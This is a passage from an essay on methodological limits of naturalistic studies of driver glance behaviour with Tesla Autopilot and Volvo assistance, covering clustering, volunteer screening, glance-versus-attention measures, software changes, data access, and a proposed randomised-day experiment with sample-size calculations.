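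None of these methods accounts for why drivers turn the system on. If a driver does so to answer a message, even a perfectly matched manual clip of the same person on the same road will come from a time when they had no message to answer.

### What 298 takeovers are worth

The 2020 paper by Morando and colleagues covers 298 takeovers by 19 Tesla owners, or about 16 each. If an owner has both hands off the wheel before one takeover, they are more likely to have them off before the next, so each further takeover by the same person adds less information than a takeover by someone new. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

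design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of events per driver, and ρ, the within-driver correlation, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between drivers. With 15.7 events per driver and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 3.9. The 298 takeovers therefore provide about as much information as 76 independent ones (298 / 3.9).

The table shows how this affects the paper's finding that drivers had no hands on the wheel before 33% of the takeovers.

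| Assumed ρ | Equivalent independent events | 95% margin of error on the 33% | Limit with unlimited events from the same 19 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | ±5 points | None |
| 0.05 | 172 | ±7 points | 380 |
| 0.2 | 76 | ±11 points | 95 |
| 0.5 | 36 | ±15 points | 38 |

The limit in the last column is the number of drivers divided by ρ. If ρ is 0.2, takeovers by these owners would be equivalent to at most 95 independent events, however long MIT filmed them. With the same ρ, 298 takeovers spread over 60 owners would be equivalent to about 166.

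For hands, a within-driver correlation of 0.2 may be too low. The Tesla owners that Shutko and colleagues filmed either mostly held the wheel or mostly didn't, which suggests a high correlation. The formula also assumes that every owner contributes the same number of takeovers. If the standard deviation of takeovers per owner were as large as the mean, the 298 takeovers would provide only as much information as about 42 independent ones.

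One unusual driver can determine a group's result. In the last of the three Volvo groups that Reagan and colleagues studied, a driver who sometimes steered with a leg accounted for 87% of the hands-free driving recorded with adaptive cruise control on during the final two weeks.

The difference between glance behavior with the system on and off is more reliable than either figure alone. Each of the 298 takeovers includes both Autopilot and manual driving by the same person, so a driver's general habit of looking around a lot affects both figures and largely cancels out. The comparison is less reliable if drivers respond to the system differently. If Autopilot makes five drivers look away far more and leaves the other 14 unchanged, the uncertainty about the average effect depends mainly on the number of drivers, not the number of takeovers. A mixed-effects model can account for this only if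 it lets both the baseline and the effect of the system vary between drivers.

### Who volunteers, and who gets screened out

Several of the Tesla samples are mostly male. Twelve of the 14 drivers in the Model 3 trial by Mueller and colleagues were men, and so were all eight in the takeover study by Yang and colleagues. The Dutch trial had ten drivers in Teslas and BMWs, and the eight whose details are known were all men, with an average age of 49. The 29 Volvo volunteers around Boston included 11 women, but all 29 had at least some college education and 17 had done graduate work.

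Researchers can correct some of this when they recruit. Russell and colleagues chose equal numbers of men and women, half aged 25 to 39 and half aged 40 to 54. But they turned away anyone with a suspended licence in the past seven years, more than two driving convictions in the past three, or a recent at-fault crash in which they had injured someone. Some of these rules applied only because Virginia Tech leased the cars, which made them state vehicles, so volunteers had to meet the same standards as state employees.

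Screening like this probably makes the drivers seem more careful than the public, whether the system is on or off. As with clustering, it should have less effect on the difference between driving with the system on and off. The measured difference would still be too small if the excluded drivers are the ones who respond most strongly to automation.

Russell's team took up to 12 clips of each kind from every driver, whether they used the automation daily or hardly at all. Their averages therefore describe a typical driver better than a typical mile. Heavy users drive most of the miles covered with a Level 2 system on, so if they look away more than light users, the averages understate how much drivers look away in a typical mile.

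All the drivers in these studies agreed to be filmed. Russell and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers seemed to get used to cameras in less than an hour. Some habits evidently take longer to return, since the volunteers in Utah texted far less in their first week than afterwards. Even when the studies show that behaviour has settled, they cannot show whether drivers would behave the same way without a camera, because they have no unfilmed drivers for comparison.

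### Looking is not the same as noticing

In September 2021, headlines presented the later paper by Morando and colleagues, which modelled glances around 290 takeovers, as proof that Autopilot makes drivers inattentive. CleanTechnica, a website that covers electric cars, objected that the paper warns against this reading, because a driver who looks off the road is not necessarily distracted. Loveday (2021), in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, wrote that readers would need to know when and why drivers looked away, and what happened as a result. He also suggested that experienced owners might look away when they trust the car and concentrate harder when they don't.

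The critics were right about what the paper shows, but it could not have provided evidence of harm, because the researchers deliberately chose non-critical takeovers. The kinds of glance that changed also make it less likely that drivers were using their spare attention to supervise better, since one would then expect more looks at the mirrors and side windows. Those became less frequent with Autopilot on, while looks at the lap and centre screen became the most frequent. Some of the looks at the screen may have been at a map, but looking at one's lap seems unlikely to help with supervision.

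Loveday's suggestion about trust can be tested, but it depends on how much looking a situation requires, and drivers do respond to that. Stapel and colleagues report that in the Swedish Volvos Morando and colleagues studied, a car ahead raised the share of time drivers spent looking at the road centre by 4%, while switching the assistance on lowered it by 3%. A difference in traffic could therefore hide an effect of the assistance or make it seem to have one when it doesn't.

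A better measure than the off-road share would count how often drivers looked in time at everything they needed to see. Approaching a busy slip road, for example, a driver needs to have checked the car ahead, the vehicles about to join and the lane alongside. A driver who stares straight ahead and never checks the slip road would fail by this standard, as Kircher, Kujala and Ahlström would agree, but would get a perfect score on a count of off-road glances. On an empty straight road, a two-second look at the screen might do no harm. However, somebody has to decide what each situation requires, and experts may disagree.

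Even this measure would miss a driver who looks without taking anything in, like those on Volvo's test track who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Being lost in thought can even improve a driver's score. Stapel and colleagues cite research in which mental distraction and fatigue made drivers scan less from side to side, which usually means more time looking straight ahead. The third Volvo group in Boston spent 9.4% of their driving time in hands-free phone conversations. They could keep their eyes on the road while they talked, but a glance record can't show how much attention they paid to it. Mueller and colleagues note that no monitoring system on sale can tell what a driver is thinking either.

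### Results from cars that no longer exist

Software updates caused difficulties for researchers in the Volvo trial in Boston. The cars received two updates during routine maintenance at a dealer, neither of which the team had requested. The paperwork recorded the updates but gave few details. The team learned what the first one did mainly because a researcher who knew the old system drove the car and noticed that the steering dropped out less often.

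Rules on hands-free driving can also differ between Teslas, so a result about Autopilot applies to one version in one country. The Teslas in the Dutch trial allowed 15 seconds of hands-free driving and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip once a driver had exceeded the limit three times. Version 8 in the United States allowed two or three minutes of hands-free driving at highway speed before the first warning.

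The cars are often out of date by the time the results appear. Reagan's team recorded its Volvo drivers between November 2016 and May 2019, and the comparison of all three groups came out in 2025. The Model 3 trial used software from 2021 and 2022 and also appeared in a journal in 2025. A buyer in 2026 can't learn from either trial how often drivers look away from the road in a Tesla that monitors their eyes.

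Some findings should stay relevant longer than others. Results about how drivers respond to a torque sensor matter much less once a camera monitors the driver instead. The finding that owners look away more when the car holds the lane depends less on the software, because the car still doesn't drift when they look away. Old cars also stay in use for years with their old features. Reagan and colleagues suggest treating their data as a benchmark for a less refined system, which seems the right use for most of the studies from 2016 to 2022.

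### Who can see the recordings?

Outsiders can check very little of this work against the original video. MIT AgeLab offers its paying partners "a selection of pre-publication papers and data". The public has DriveSeg, an open dataset that MIT and Toyota released for self-driving research, according to MIT News. It includes 67 ten-second clips from the MIT study, with labels for the objects on the road, according to I-Connect007's *MIT and Toyota Release Innovative Dataset to Accelerate Autonomous Driving Research*. These clips total about 11 minutes and show the road, so they can't be used to check where drivers looked.

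Virginia Tech is more open. It funded its own Level 2 study, and *VTTI L2 Naturalistic Driving Study* describes the recordings as available for a wide range of research questions. There is also a supporting dataset for the 771 clips that Anderson and colleagues analysed on roads with junctions. Anyone can open an account on a website run by the US Transportation Research Board and view summaries from SHRP 2, the large American study of crashes. Researchers who want more detail need a licence and ethics approval, and must work in a secure facility to see anything that could identify a driver. But SHRP 2 recorded its drivers before Level 2 systems were on sale.

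Companies with an interest in the results often help fund these studies. NHTSA paid for the trial by Russell and colleagues, but nine companies, including Tesla, General Motors and Volvo, reviewed its methods. BMW, a leasing company, the insurance broker Aon and government bodies supported the Dutch data collection. IIHS, which insurers fund, paid for the analysis of the Model 3 trial, which used recordings from MIT's industry consortium. These funders don't all want the same answer, and MIT's consortium has paid for research whose results were probably unwelcome to carmakers. Unpublished results are a greater worry, because outsiders have no way of seeing them.

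Privacy is a good reason to withhold video of drivers' faces, but a weaker one to withhold the coded glances. A table could give each driver an ID number and list when each glance started and ended, the area the driver looked at, and whether the system was on. It would identify hardly anyone, especially without dates or locations. Outsiders could use it to recalculate the off-road share with mirrors counted as road, or to check whether one driver produced most of the long glances.

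### Letting chance decide each morning

To separate the system's effect from drivers' choices, researchers could randomly choose the days on which the system is available. Drivers would find out only when they started the car, too late to plan the week's long trips around it. They could use the system as they liked on the days it was available, and automatic emergency braking would keep working on the days it was not. Over enough days, quiet roads, bad weather and urgent messages would be about equally common under both conditions. The Utah trial came close, with one random day a week without automation, but it measured secondary tasks rather than glances.

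The analysis would have to compare all highway driving on days when the system is available with all highway driving on days when it isn't. Counting only the minutes with the system on would again let the driver's choice of when to use it affect the result. Suppose drivers look away 19% of the time on days with the system available and 16% on days without it. The three-point difference is the effect of having the system available. If drivers use it for 60% of their highway time, as in the Dutch trial, the effect while it is on would be 3 ÷ 0.6, or five points. The five-point estimate assumes that having the system available doesn't change how people drive when they are steering. It would be wrong if drivers saved their messages for when the car is steering, though the three-point estimate would still hold.

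Randomising by day also prevents the effect of a software update from being mistaken for an effect of the system, because days with and without the system both continue after the update.

How many drivers would this take? Suppose a driver's off-road share varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the true effect of the system varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 4. With 20 days of each kind, the variance of one driver's measured difference is

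V = 4² + 6² × (1/20 + 1/20) = 19.6

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 7.84 × V ÷ d² drivers, where V is the variance of that difference across drivers. Detecting a three-point difference takes about 17 drivers, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 154. Doubling the number of days per driver would reduce the 154 only to about 140, because most of the variance comes from differences between people.

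Forty working days take eight weeks per driver, so testing 154 drivers with ten cars, the number Russell and colleagues had, would take nearly two and a half years. The drivers would also need to be paid. Russell's volunteers received up to $500 for four weeks. A carmaker could run the experiment much faster by asking thousands of owners for permission to switch the system off through software on random days, and refunding them for the lost use. But the carmaker would control both the experiment and the data, so outside researchers would need access from the start.

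The ethical problems are manageable. Researchers would be withholding a benefit on days without the system if it prevents crashes, or allowing a danger on days with it if it causes them. Since the crash evidence doesn't clearly show which is true, both seem acceptable with informed consent. A more immediate danger is that a driver used to automated steering lets go of the wheel on a day without it. The car would need to make the system's status obvious and signal clearly that it is unavailable when the driver tries to switch it on.

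Researchers would also have to decide what to do when they see someone asleep at the wheel. If the recorder stores video in the car, they may not see this until weeks later, too late to help. A live alert would protect the driver but would also change the behaviour under study. Ethics boards may prefer to exclude people with bad driving records, and researchers would then learn less about the drivers who are most likely to misuse the system.
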